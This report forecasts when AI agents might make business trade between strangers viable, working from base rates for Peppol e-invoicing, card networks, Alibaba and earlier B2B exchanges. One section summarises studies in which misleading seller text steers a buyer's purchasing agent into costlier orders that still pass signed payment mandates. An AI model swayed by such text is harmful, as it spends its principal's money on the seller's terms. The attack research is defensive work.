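When a Belgian printer bills a café, the printer's software sends the invoice to the printer's access point, a company that connects firms to the network. That access point uses the café's identifier, such as its VAT number, to look up the café's access point and sends the invoice there. The café's access point then delivers it to the café's accounting software. The two firms and their two access points are the "four corners". A card payment has the same layout, with a bank on each side.

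The printer needs a contract only with its own access point. The access points don't need contracts with each other because they all sign the same Service Provider Agreement. OpenPeppol's *Peppol Authority Agreement* lists this document, another for the national authorities that oversee the access points, and a set of common regulations. Without a shared agreement, the French market's 111 access points would need 6,105 separate agreements to connect every pair.

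Access points can connect strangers, but an invoice normally follows an order, so the printer and the café have already agreed on a sale. Peppol does not check whether the menus were any good or whether the café can pay, and the two firms bear any losses from a bad sale. Peppol's growth is therefore better evidence for open connection than for open trade.

### What the mandates did

Since 1 January 2026, Belgium has required VAT-registered firms to send each other structured electronic invoices. The rule covers only domestic trade between resident businesses (VATCalc, *2026 B2B Peppol e-Invoicing; 2028 e-Reporting to govt*). Two firms can agree on another format that meets European standards, but both must still be able to use Peppol. Fines for firms without the required technology start at €1,500 and rise to €5,000, according to VATupdate.

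Many Belgian firms waited until the last moment to comply. Andersen's *PEPPOL COUNTDOWN* (2025) reports that fewer than half appeared compliant two weeks before the deadline. According to sharedserviceslink's *Just over 1 month in and Belgium is smashing records* (2026), 1,050,824 companies had registered by the end of January, about two years after the government launched the legislation, and firms acting in good faith had a three-month grace period.

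Belgian firms had sent more than 25 million invoices through Peppol by January, according to a VATupdate summary of figures from the Belgian employers' federation. That is only about 24 per registered company. Use may have risen since, but when private hubs mandated joining, sign-ups also grew faster than messages.

France grew even faster before its mandate took effect on 1 September 2026. It added 622,702 participants in June, more than twice Belgium's best month, according to sharedserviceslink's *France becomes largest Peppol market* (2026). *Peppol Network Passes 7 Million Participants* (West, 2026) reports that the whole network had 7,118,671 identifiers by 30 August, a quarter more than 30 days earlier, and that France accounted for 98% of the increase. France and Belgium together probably hold almost four-fifths of the total.

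These are identifiers rather than firms, as sharedserviceslink's *France now has the highest number of Peppol participants* (2026) warns. A firm can have one identifier based on its VAT number and another based on its company number. Belgium had 2.1 million identifiers in August, about twice the number of companies that had registered by January. If that ratio applied everywhere, Peppol would connect about 3.5 million firms.

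Firms that already have a good alternative may make little use of Peppol. Finnish firms send 325 million transactions a year through a national network but only 780,000 through Peppol, or 0.2% as many, according to OpenPeppol's *E-Invoicing without borders*. Finland set up its Peppol authority only in 2023, so use may still grow. But the contrast with Belgium suggests that law rather than convenience produced most of Peppol's recent growth.

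### What the three networks had in common

| | Payment cards | Alibaba.com | Peppol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Scheme-based trade | Hub-led trade | Connection under a scheme |
| Time to scale | About 20 years, to half of 1% of consumer spending | 25 years, to about $60 billion a year | 18 years, to 7 million identifiers |
| Who bears the losses | The shop, then its acquirer; the issuer if the cardholder doesn't pay | The supplier, then Alibaba if the guarantee applies | The buyer and seller |
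| Who can expel a member | The network expels banks, and acquirers drop shops | Alibaba | Authorities remove access points, and access points drop firms |
| Did law compel use? | No | No | Yes, in its largest markets |

In all three networks, a firm joins by signing one contract with a company that can later expel it. Open-edi and UDDI had no such company. FACNET registered its suppliers, but buyers still had to check them.

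The gatekeepers also had a lasting source of income, which UDDI and many B2B exchanges lacked. Shops pay acquirers, suppliers pay Alibaba, and firms generally pay their access points, directly or as part of a software subscription.

Each network also had a way to bring in one side before the other had much reason to join. Bank of America mailed out cards, Alibaba let buyers search without paying, and Belgium required all its firms to be ready on the same day, but Open-edi had nothing similar.

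Covering losses seems to matter most when the parties are strangers. Card networks and Alibaba both cover losses, while Peppol doesn't need to because its users have usually agreed on a sale already. UDDI, Open-edi and ebXML were meant for strangers but didn't cover losses either.

These features improve a network's chances but don't ensure its success. The shopper cards had a bank's backing, a contract with each shop and income from fees, but about three-quarters of them had closed by 1957. Some of the features may also result from success, since a large platform can afford guarantees that a small one can't. Alibaba, for example, was already well established when it launched Trade Assurance.

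The three networks are evidence that hub-led and scheme-based trade between strangers can become very large. None of them is evidence for trade without a scheme, and forecasters still have no successful precedent for strangers trading at scale without either a platform or common rules.

### Base rates for time to scale

| Base rate | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First general-purpose card to half of 1% of consumer spending | About 20 years, in 1 case | Estimated; covers mostly consumers |
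| First general-purpose card to half of families holding a bank card | About 36 years, in 1 case | Counts cardholders, not spending |
| Alibaba.com's launch to about $60 billion of trade a year | 25 years, in 1 case | Relies on a company forecast; includes repeat orders |
| Trade Assurance's launch to the same level | 9 years, in 1 case | The site was already large |
| Peppol's start to 7 million identifiers | 18 years, in 1 case | Mostly due to mandates; carries invoices |
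| Belgian legislation to 1 million registered companies | About 2 years, in 1 case | Compulsory; counts sign-ups |
| Bank shopper cards still operating in 1957 | 27 of about 100 | Local cards from mostly small banks |
| General-purpose cards from before 1958 still independent at the end of the decade | 1 of 7 | Covers only the cards that one history names |

The three networks took 18 to 25 years from their beginnings to reach a large scale. The time is shorter if a forecaster counts from when the main pieces were in place. BankAmericard reached 565,000 shops 12 years after its launch, and Alibaba reached about $60 billion of trade 9 years after its order guarantee began.

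All these times come from networks chosen because they succeeded, so they show how long success takes but not how often it happens. A success rate of 3 in 7, calculated by adding these three networks to the four failed attempts at open trade, would depend entirely on how many famous successes someone decided to include. Counts that start with a whole group, such as the 100 shopper cards or the exchanges open in April 2000, are a much better basis for estimating whether a new network will survive.

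## Deciding how far AI agents justify departing from the base rates

The historical record provides two kinds of base rate: how often attempts to get strangers trading by computer succeeded, and how long the successful ones took. AI agents could change either one, but a forecaster should adjust them only for obstacles that agents shrink or enlarge. The base rates already reflect any obstacle that agents leave unchanged, because it held back the earlier systems too.

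To put numbers on these adjustments, a forecaster can take "a little" to mean multiplying the odds of success by 1.5 or cutting the time by a fifth, and "a lot" to mean multiplying the odds by 3 or halving the time. A 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 27% after a small adjustment and 43% after a large one. These sizes are judgements, and a forecaster who disagrees can substitute others.

### The cost of connecting

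Language models can now do much of the field-matching that each new EDI partner required. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *SAGAI-MID*, built a program that translates messages between two computer systems that use different formats. They tested six models on ten tasks, such as adapting to a weather service that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and rearranges its fields. The best model got 90% of its translations right at the first attempt, and all its test runs together cost 18 cents.

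All six models almost always found the right fields, and most of their errors were in the values. On the two hardest tasks, one of which involved converting units, the models averaged only 50% to 56%. The more accurate of two methods had the model write a small, reusable translation program. A correct program handles every later message without the model, but a faulty one repeats its mistake each time, such as turning 48 dozen parts into 48 single parts.

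Suppose a new trading relationship needs four translations, for the order, the acknowledgment, the ship notice and the invoice. If each has an independent 90% chance of being right first time, all four are right in 66% of relationships. In the other third, someone has to find and fix at least one mistake. Format checks won't find a mistake such as the wrong unit, since 48 is a valid quantity in either unit. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) makes the same point about invoices, whose fields must be present and also match the source document.

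*Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) measured the time saved inside one company. Experts at Bosch match vehicle records from different sources, where one may list an engine as 1,000 cc and another as 1.0 litre. A system that combines a language model with fixed rules cut the median time per make of car from 10.5 days with spreadsheets to 1.5 days. The study of experts' time was small, and the system still missed at least one correct match for an average of a third of the records across seven makes, with a range from 14% to 60%.

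In a deliberately difficult test, models working alone chose a match that satisfied the basic rules only about 10% of the time, whatever their size. All of them reached 100% once the system had ruled out impossible matches, such as those pairing engines of different sizes. The system found many of its rules by studying matches that experts had already confirmed. Two parties connecting for the first time have no such matches to learn from, so connecting them would probably take more work than Bosch's figures suggest.

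The protocols agents use to exchange messages have a similar gap. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 of them in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most handle delivery and format well but do little to help two agents check that they mean the same thing. An agent booking a flight to Springfield can send a valid request without establishing which Springfield. A capable model can ask which one is meant, but developers still have to decide, for each application, when an agent should ask and what counts as an answer. Some of the old connection cost therefore returns as this less visible design work.

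A larger saving may come from not having to connect in advance. Early adopters of Open-edi and ebXML had few partners with compatible software, but a buyer's agent can use a supplier's ordinary web shop or existing interface. Such purchases count under the forecast question. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that agents working directly through the interfaces of business software outperformed agents with purpose-built connectors. In one test, an agent found the iPad it was meant to order but couldn't buy it because its connector had no tool for placing orders.

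Suppliers can still gain by adapting. In an experiment in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), redesigning an interface for agents cut failures caused by ambiguity, such as wrong identifiers, from 28% to 4%. But a supplier has to do this only once for all its buyers. The agents in both studies had been given access to the business systems they worked with, whereas Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that a business may refuse access to an unknown buyer's agent.

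Cheaper connections justify forecasting a much shorter time to scale, but only slightly higher odds of success. B2B exchanges also replaced many separate connections with one, and ebXML's designers aimed to make each connection cheap, but neither led many companies to trade with strangers.

### Bargaining between agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that offered everything the customer wanted.

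Suppose a customer wants a meal that usually costs $11, at a restaurant with live music. The simulation values a meal that meets this request at twice its usual price, or $22. Paying $10 for it leaves the customer $12 better off. If the restaurant has no music, the meal is worth nothing and the customer is $10 worse off.

When the researchers gave agents the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the ideal result. Agents that had to search did worse, but most commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. That rule ignored amenities such as live music, so the agents evidently learned something useful by asking.

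Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 led to worse purchases, reducing customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. All of them favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. The first business to answer typically had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later rivals, so a supplier could gain more by responding faster than by improving its product.

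Changing the rules could correct this bias. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with traders who profit from being microseconds faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes one remedy, the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and treats them all as simultaneous. A buyer's agent could likewise gather offers until a deadline and then compare them. The models in the Microsoft study are also more than a year old, and today's may already compare offers better. The bias is therefore a weak reason to delay the forecast.

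In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI, Claude, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated with the others in the office chat system for a week, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to swap the goods.

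Both experiments show that agents can find a match and agree on a price without help, but neither tested whether strangers can rely on each other. Microsoft's simulation ended with payment, so no business could take the money and send nothing. Anthropic's traders were colleagues, so anyone who cheated would have had to face the victim at work.

Agents might make it cheaper to check an unfamiliar supplier. Under FACNET, a federal buyer could spend more on checking a new supplier than the supplier's lower price would save. If an agent can read a supplier's registration, reviews and past disputes for a dollar, it becomes worth checking suppliers that offer smaller savings. In Microsoft's simulation, the stronger models mostly resisted fake awards and invented reviews, while several weaker ones sent more money to businesses that used these tactics. But establishing that a firm is reliable is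 harder than discounting its exaggerated claims, and a new firm has few records for an agent to read.

### What a signature leaves open

In the payment protocol AP2, a valid signature on a mandate shows who approved an order and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent chose well.

Suppose an agent may spend up to $400 on drill bits and compares two listings. A misleading statement by one of the sellers leads the agent to choose the more expensive set. The order matches the listing and is within the limit, so all the signatures are valid. Tests in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) showed that sellers' text can influence purchases this way. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier test of AP2, also concluded that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv,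 2026), AP2's newer version still has this gap, because it protects the order after signing but not the messages and outside information that shape it beforehand.

Better models may reduce the danger. False factual claims misled all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but one of the two models from other companies almost always resisted them, so training can probably help. However, a firm choosing an agent can't easily tell whether it is resistant, because neither price nor developer reliably predicted resistance.

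Louck and colleagues also designed checks that block an order if it differs from what the seller displayed. These checks can't detect a poor choice between genuine listings, so the system asks the user to confirm any spending that the original instructions didn't authorize. An order that a person confirms doesn't count towards the forecast. Firms can avoid these requests by setting a budget in advance, but then they bear the cost of bad choices within it.

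*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agent commerce and identifies 12 ways a failure in one part of a system can cause harm in another, such as when misleading text leads an agent to make an irreversible payment. It also cites an unaudited estimate that agents on the Virtuals platform had made more than $3 million of deals with each other without escrow or any check on delivery. Some owners will evidently let agents trade unprotected. But the people who published the estimate used it to argue for a standard that holds payment until an evaluator has judged the work, which would make the trade scheme-based.

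Laboratory attacks don't show how often agents lose money in practice, and field evidence is scarce. Aviv had to build a test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. Insurers also lack data. They need a record of purchases and losses to set a price, and the forecast question requires a published price. Platforms and card networks have an advantage because they already hold years of records on their sellers.

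The forecast for hub-led and scheme-based trade needs no adjustment for trust, because a platform or card network can expel sellers that mislead agents and compensate the buyers, much as it does with other kinds of fraud. In trade without a scheme, nobody can do either, and buyers can lose money to sellers that mislead their agents as well as to non-delivery. This new risk lowers the odds for such trade a little, though cheaper checks on suppliers are a reason not to lower them further.

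### Keeping terms private

Some firms avoided B2B exchanges because they feared revealing their orders and prices to competitors. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) examines whether agents could share a record of their dealings while keeping such terms private. In its design, each agent signs its offers and decisions and adds them to a common record, so participants who join later can trace how a deal came about.

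In one invented case, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a disruption. Hotel A offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, B offers 100 at 580, and C offers 80 at 650. The hotels are competitors, so none may see another's offer. The airline must also hide its budget and the number of rooms it still needs, because a hotel that knows the airline is 80 rooms short late in the evening can raise its price.

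Under these rules, each hotel can read only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline's private records connect the three deals. The common record becomes three two-party channels with the airline as the hub, the same hub-and-spoke pattern as in EDI. Eberhardt and Habiba attribute this result to the hotels' need for secrecy, so any other technology for sharing records would lead to the same result.

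Information can still leak between separate channels. In the example, the airline asks hotel A to accept 560 dirhams because hotel B has offered 580, so the counter-offer gives A a hint about B's price. A sealed-bid tender with rules announced in advance could prevent this, but it would replace the free bargaining that agents make easy.

This is a design study. No airline or hotel used the system, and its commercial controls exist only as specifications. The airline and hotels in the example already had a framework agreement, so they weren't strangers. The finding also applies only to competing bidders. A buyer, a supplier and a compliance adviser working on the same deal might be willing to share a record.

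A 1983 economics proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which Aldridge describes, also suggests that better software won't stop secrecy from blocking worthwhile deals. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit, pursue their own interests and are free to walk away. In general, no bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile deal between them without an outside subsidy. For example, a part might cost the supplier $100 and be worth $106 to the buyer. If the supplier asks for $104 and the buyer offers $102, each hoping for a better price, they may lose a deal that would have left them $6 better off in total. Agents can exchange offers faster than people, but they have the same reason to hide their owners' limits.

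Confidentiality is therefore no reason to change the forecast, because agents don't remove the need for it and it was never the best-supported explanation for why exchanges failed.

### Competing on price

Suppliers disliked exchanges that made them compete on price alone. Agents could help by comparing other features. In Microsoft's simulation, they asked about amenities that the menus didn't show. Aldridge argues that agents can state with little effort how much their owners care about a few features, even though ranking every possible offer would be impractical. A building contractor's agent could report that next-morning delivery matters more than a 3% discount, and a local distributor could then win the order without being the cheapest.

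Agents could also increase the pressure on price. Asking for a quote takes an agent almost no effort, so a buyer that used to ask three suppliers might ask nineteen. If quotes are spread evenly between $90 and $110, the lowest of three averages $95 and the lowest of nineteen averages $91. A supplier with costs of $92 can typically underbid two rivals and still make a profit, but it typically can't do so when it faces eighteen.

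Small suppliers could be even worse off if their agents are weaker than their customers'. In two of the four versions of its market, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal odds. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial given the median price of $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred the weaker one's results. A supplier could likewise lose money to a large customer's agent for some time before noticing.

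AI agents currently tend to accept the first offer, which puts little pressure on sellers to compete on price. As models improve, they may compare more offers and push prices down harder. The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from suppliers deciding whether to join a market, so the forecast should not change.

### Fast models and slower firms

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most had underestimated AI's progress. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, the two companies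 had reached $100 billion by July.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but models scored 72.6%. They also underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. Even among computing and publishing firms, where the share is above 60%, many don't use it.

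Businesses have adopted AI much faster than they adopted EDI. EDI had reached only about 1.4% of US businesses 22 years after its first standards, while AI reached 25% about four years after the launch of ChatGPT. This comparison overstates the difference, because a single employee with a chatbot can make a firm an AI user, while an EDI user needed a trading partner. A firm that drafts emails with AI may also be years away from letting an agent spend money unsupervised.

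Todd's finding is a good reason to expect models to make fewer data-mapping errors soon, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly finance departments will raise agents' spending limits. The revenue figures are more relevant than the test scores because they show that customers have paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected. They support shortening the estimated time to scale slightly more than cheaper connection alone would.

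### Whether to discard the analogy

The best argument for discarding the analogy is that earlier systems each removed one obstacle and left people to deal with the others, whereas a single agent can handle every step from search to order. Several obstacles, each enough to prevent a deal, could then shrink together. A buyer can also start using an agent before suppliers change anything. On this view, a handful of failures from the 1990s and 2000s have little bearing on agents, and a forecaster who relies on them will repeat the mistake that Todd found.

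The best argument for keeping the base rates is that the remaining obstacles come from conflicting interests, which greater intelligence doesn't remove. A more capable buyer's agent may detect more tricks, but a dishonest seller can use a more capable agent too. Market rules can also matter more than the traders' skill. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders bid at random, restricted only by a ban on loss-making trades. They captured nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as human traders did. If the rules explain most of that result, better agents may contribute less to trade between strangers than a network that expels cheats and covers losses.

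The argument for discarding the analogy with EDI and B2B exchanges is stronger when forecasting speed, because researchers have measured large savings in the work of connecting systems. But there is a better case for keeping the analogy when forecasting whether strangers will trade and under whose rules. Nobody has yet shown that agents make unknown firms more reliable, and buyers also have reason to worry about their own agents' choices.

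| Factor | Odds with a hub or scheme | Odds without a scheme | Time to reach scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of connecting | Up a little | Up a little | Shorter by a lot |
| Trust between strangers | No change | Down a little | No change |
| Confidentiality | No change | No change | No change |
| Competing on price | No change | No change | No change |
| Pace of AI progress | No change | No change | Shorter by a little |

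For trade without a scheme, the two changes to the odds cancel out, so the base rate from Open-edi, ebXML and UDDI stays at about 20%. The two reductions in time partly overlap, since cheaper connection is one reason firms might adopt agents quickly. Applying both would cut a 15-year precedent to 6 years, while applying only the larger would cut it to 7½, so a forecaster should allow for anything from 6 to 7½ years.

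## Working out dates and probabilities

For agent commerce to become viable, a form of trade has to catch on, grow to 1% of US B2B e-commerce and attract someone willing to cover its losses at a published price. A forecaster can estimate a chance for each condition and multiply them:

> chance of being viable by a given year = chance of catching on × chance of growing fast enough × chance of cover

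With chances of 50%, 40% and 90%, for example, the answer is 18%.

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates. Several inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and repeat the arithmetic.

The forecast covers trade between strangers, whether hub-led, scheme-based or without a scheme. Orders that agents place with a hub's existing suppliers don't count, because the hub and its suppliers already know each other. But these orders are the nearest equivalent to EDI, so the calculation also tests them against the 1% threshold for comparison.

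### The base rates together

| Base rate | Count | Use in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open-edi, ebXML and UDDI becoming a common way for strangers to trade | 0 of 3 (0 of 4 with FACNET) | Chance without a scheme |
| Independent exchanges surviving 27 months | 43 of every 100 | Chance for scheme-based trade |
| German independents surviving four years | 7 of 14 | Check on the row above |
| Bank shopper cards still operating in 1957 | 27 of about 100 | Check on scheme-based trade |
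| General-purpose cards from before 1958 still independent at the end of the decade | 1 of 7 | Check on scheme-based trade |
| Food and farm sites with strong backing that survived | 13 of 21 | Chance for hub-led trade |
| Other food and farm sites that survived | 58 of 107 | Check on the row above |
| Marketplaces of all types active in September 2004 | 55 of every 100 | Check on both |
| Exchanges known to have handled 1% of US B2B e-commerce | 2 of about 1,800 | Warning that survival isn't scale |
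| EDI users that adopted because customers required or requested it | 40 of every 100 (US) | Background to the comparison |
| EDI users of types facing high pressure | 8 of 54 (Netherlands) | Background to the comparison |
| Dependent suppliers willing to adopt EDI | 3 of 3 (Canada) | Background to the comparison |
| EDI's first standards to half of 1% of sales | 10–15 years | Time for hub-led trade |
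| EDI's first standards to 7% of wholesalers' sales | 25 years | None, since the level is too high |
| Alibaba.com's launch to about $60 billion a year | 25 years | Time for hub-led trade |
| Trade Assurance's launch to the same level | 9 years | None, since the site was already large |
| First general-purpose card to half of 1% of consumer spending | About 20 years | Time for scheme-based trade |
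| First general-purpose card to half of families holding a bank card | About 36 years | None, since it counts holders |
| Peppol's start to 7 million identifiers | 18 years | None, since it carries invoices |
| Belgian legislation to 1 million registered companies | About 2 years | None, since it counts sign-ups |

### The chance of catching on

For trade without a scheme, the record is three failures. A forecaster who took it literally would put the chance of success at zero, which is far too confident. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the small-sample correction that gave the earlier estimate of 20%:

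> estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no cases it gives 50%, and much of the 20% comes from that assumption. Combined with the three failures, the same assumption gives a 90% chance that the true success rate is between 1% and 53%. If one of the three attempts had succeeded, the estimate would have been 40%. The attempts also shared designers and took place in the same period, and if they amount to only one independent case, the estimate is 33%. Thirty independent failures would have given an estimate of 3%.

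The other two forms have more cases. The closest match to hub-led trade is the 21 food and farm sites that large firms backed, 13 of which survived. Laplace's rule gives an estimated survival rate of 14/23, or 61%. The closest match to scheme-based trade is the independent exchanges, 43% of which survived. The card networks in the table have worse records, but they were new, whereas Visa and Mastercard already connect millions of shops.

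AI agents make connecting cheaper, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 for all three forms of trade. The odds for hub-led trade rise from 14:9 to 21:9, a chance of 70%. The odds for scheme-based trade rise from 43:57 to about 65:57, a chance of 53%. For trade without a scheme, the risk that sellers mislead a buyer's agent divides the odds by 1.5, which cancels the increase and keeps the chance at 20%. The other factors don't change the odds.

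Surviving is much easier than reaching 1% of US B2B e-commerce, so these chances are too high for any single platform. But the forecast question is about the combined share of all platforms or networks of one form, and several large ones already exist, which makes the chances too low. The calculation assumes that these two errors roughly cancel, which is one of its weaker assumptions.

### How far trade has to grow

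The threshold of about $88 billion comes from scaling up 2019 figures, and newer data support it. Wholesalers' e-commerce was $3.76 trillion in 2022, according to a Census Bureau table reprinted by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. For manufacturers, UNCTAD's *Business e-commerce sales and the role of online platforms* (2024) assumes that e-commerce kept its 2021 share of sales, 69.6%. If manufacturers' sales grew by 27% between 2019 and 2022, as Digital Commerce 360's totals for manufacturing and distribution did, their e-commerce came to about $5.1 trillion. The two sectors would then total $8.8 trillion, and 1% of that is about $88 billion. Total sales rose by only 1.8% over the next three years, so the threshold doesn't need updating.

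Trade without a scheme has the best-measured starting point. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM, found that about $52.7 million had passed through the x402 payment protocol since May 2025. Hodge removed accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

Hodge then estimated how much of this money came from agents, since payments from an ordinary script leave an identical record. Under a loose test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the money under the loose test and 0.6% under the strict test, or $1.4 million and $0.1 million a year.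 The calculation uses the higher figure because both tests exclude agents that keep paying one service the same price, as a script would.

Nobody publishes the value of business purchases by agents on card networks or large platforms. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported after Visa's October 2026 earnings call that Visa saw promise in B2B payments by agents but that transactions remained limited. The calculation uses guesses of $10 million a year for scheme-based trade, $100 million for hub-led trade, and $1 billion for agents' orders from a hub's existing suppliers. The hub-led guess is higher than the scheme-based one because Alipay's experience suggests that volume comes sooner where one company controls every step. Any of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten.

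The number of times trade must double is log2(target / current). For example, growing from $1 to $8 takes log2(8) = 3 doublings. Hub-led trade needs log2($88 billion / $100 million) = log2(880), or about 9.8 doublings.

### How fast it might double

Three periods of early growth from the historical record give a range of doubling times.

| Speed | Precedent | Doubling time | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
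| Fast | Shops accepting BankAmericard, 1966–70 | 15 months | 6 months |
| Middling | US firms using EDI, about 1992–97 | 30 months | 12 months |
| Slow | Shops accepting BankAmericard, 1959–66 | 65 months | 26 months |

The last column applies both time adjustments for agents. Cheaper connection halves the time and faster AI progress cuts it by a fifth, so together they multiply it by 0.4. The two adjustments overlap, so 0.4 is the more generous choice.

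Growth slows once a channel becomes large. Manufacturers' e-commerce rose from $729.6 billion in 1999 to nearly $4.0 trillion in 2018, according to Census figures in AutoInformed, which means it took almost eight years to double. It already made up 18% of shipments in 1999, so it is a poor guide to trade that has barely begun. (The starting figure also changed a great deal. The U.S. Census Bureau first put it at $485 billion.)

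Multiplying the doublings by the adjusted times, and counting from 2026, gives these dates for reaching $88 billion:

| Form | Trade a year now | Doublings | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-led, strangers | $100 million (assumed) | 9.8 | 2031 | 2036 | 2047 |
| Scheme-based | $10 million (assumed) | 13.1 | 2033 | 2039 | 2054 |
| Without a scheme | $1.4 million (estimated from payments) | 15.9 | 2034 | 2042 | 2060 |
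| *Comparison: hub-led, existing suppliers* | $1 billion (assumed) | 6.5 | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |

For trade without a scheme, even a yearly doubling looks optimistic on recent evidence. After filtering, monthly x402 payments peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and had fallen 77% by May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. That fall left about $1.2 million a month. Payments in the week of 17 August came to $367,950, or about $1.6 million a month, according to Cryptopolitan (2026). The two counts may filter traffic differently, but both are well below the peak. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* also reports that roughly 4,000 accounts make about 90% of the spending.

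### From speeds to chances

A forecaster needs a probability for every possible growth rate, not just three dates. The calculation assigns a 10% chance that trade doubles faster than every 6 months and a 50% chance that it doubles faster than every 12. Doubling times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on which halving the time and doubling it are equal steps. Under this distribution, there is about a 10% chance that trade takes longer to double than the 26 months in the slow case.

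To reach the threshold by 2035, hub-led trade must fit 9.8 doublings into nine years, or one every 11 months. The chance of growing at least that fast is

> Φ(log2(11/12) / 0.78) = 44%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, a function that any spreadsheet provides. The 0.78 sets the width of the curve so that 6 months falls at the 10% mark.

A second estimate uses the time whole networks took to reach a comparable level, which was about 12½ years for EDI and 25 for Alibaba.com. Taking 18 years as a value between them and multiplying by 0.4 gives 7.2 years for hub-led trade. The same factor reduces the 20 years for cards to 8 for scheme-based trade. Both periods are counted from 2025, the year many of the agent protocols and shopping services date from. With the same spread as before, hub-led trade has a Φ(log2(10/7.2) / 0.78) = 73% chance of arriving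 by 2035. Trade without a scheme has no successful precedent, so it has only the first estimate.

We give three-quarters of the weight to the date estimated from doublings and a quarter to the date estimated from time since launch, because the doublings start from how much agents buy now. Counting years from launch gives the same date whether trade is thriving or has stalled.

| Form | Year | From doublings (¾) | From launch (¼) | Weighted chance |
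|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-led, strangers | 2028 | 0.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| | 2030 | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| | 2035 | 44% | 73% | 51% |
| Scheme-based | 2028 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 0.9% |
| | 2030 | 1.4% | 19% | 6% |
| | 2035 | 24% | 66% | 35% |
| Without a scheme | 2028 | Under 0.1% | None | Under 0.1% |
| | 2030 | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| | 2035 | 15% | None | 15% |

Assuming each form of trade catches on, hub-led trade has an even chance of reaching the threshold by about 2035, scheme-based trade by about 2038 and trade without a scheme by about 2042.

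### The estimates

The remaining input is the chance that someone covers the losses at a published price once trade is large enough. For hub-led trade it is 90%, since Alibaba already sells Trade Assurance to suppliers. Card networks also cover non-delivery, but their figure is slightly lower, at 80%, because banks, merchants and networks are still negotiating how their rules on fraud and chargebacks should apply to agents, according to a former Visa executive interviewed in LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*. Without a scheme, an insurer would have to price the risk with few records of past losses, so 50% may be too high.

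| Form | Chance of catching on | Chance of cover | Viable by 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-led, strangers | 70% | 90% | 1% | 6% | 32% |
| Scheme-based | 53% | 80% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Without a scheme | 20% | 50% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1.5% |
| *Comparison: hub-led, existing suppliers* | 70% | Not required | 2% | 14% | 51% |

The figure for hub-led trade by 2035, for example, is 70% × 51% × 90% = 32%.

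The chance that at least one form of commerce between strangers is viable by 2035 is between 32% and 49%. It would be 49% only if no two forms could both become viable. Better agents would help all of them, so the lower part of the range is more realistic.

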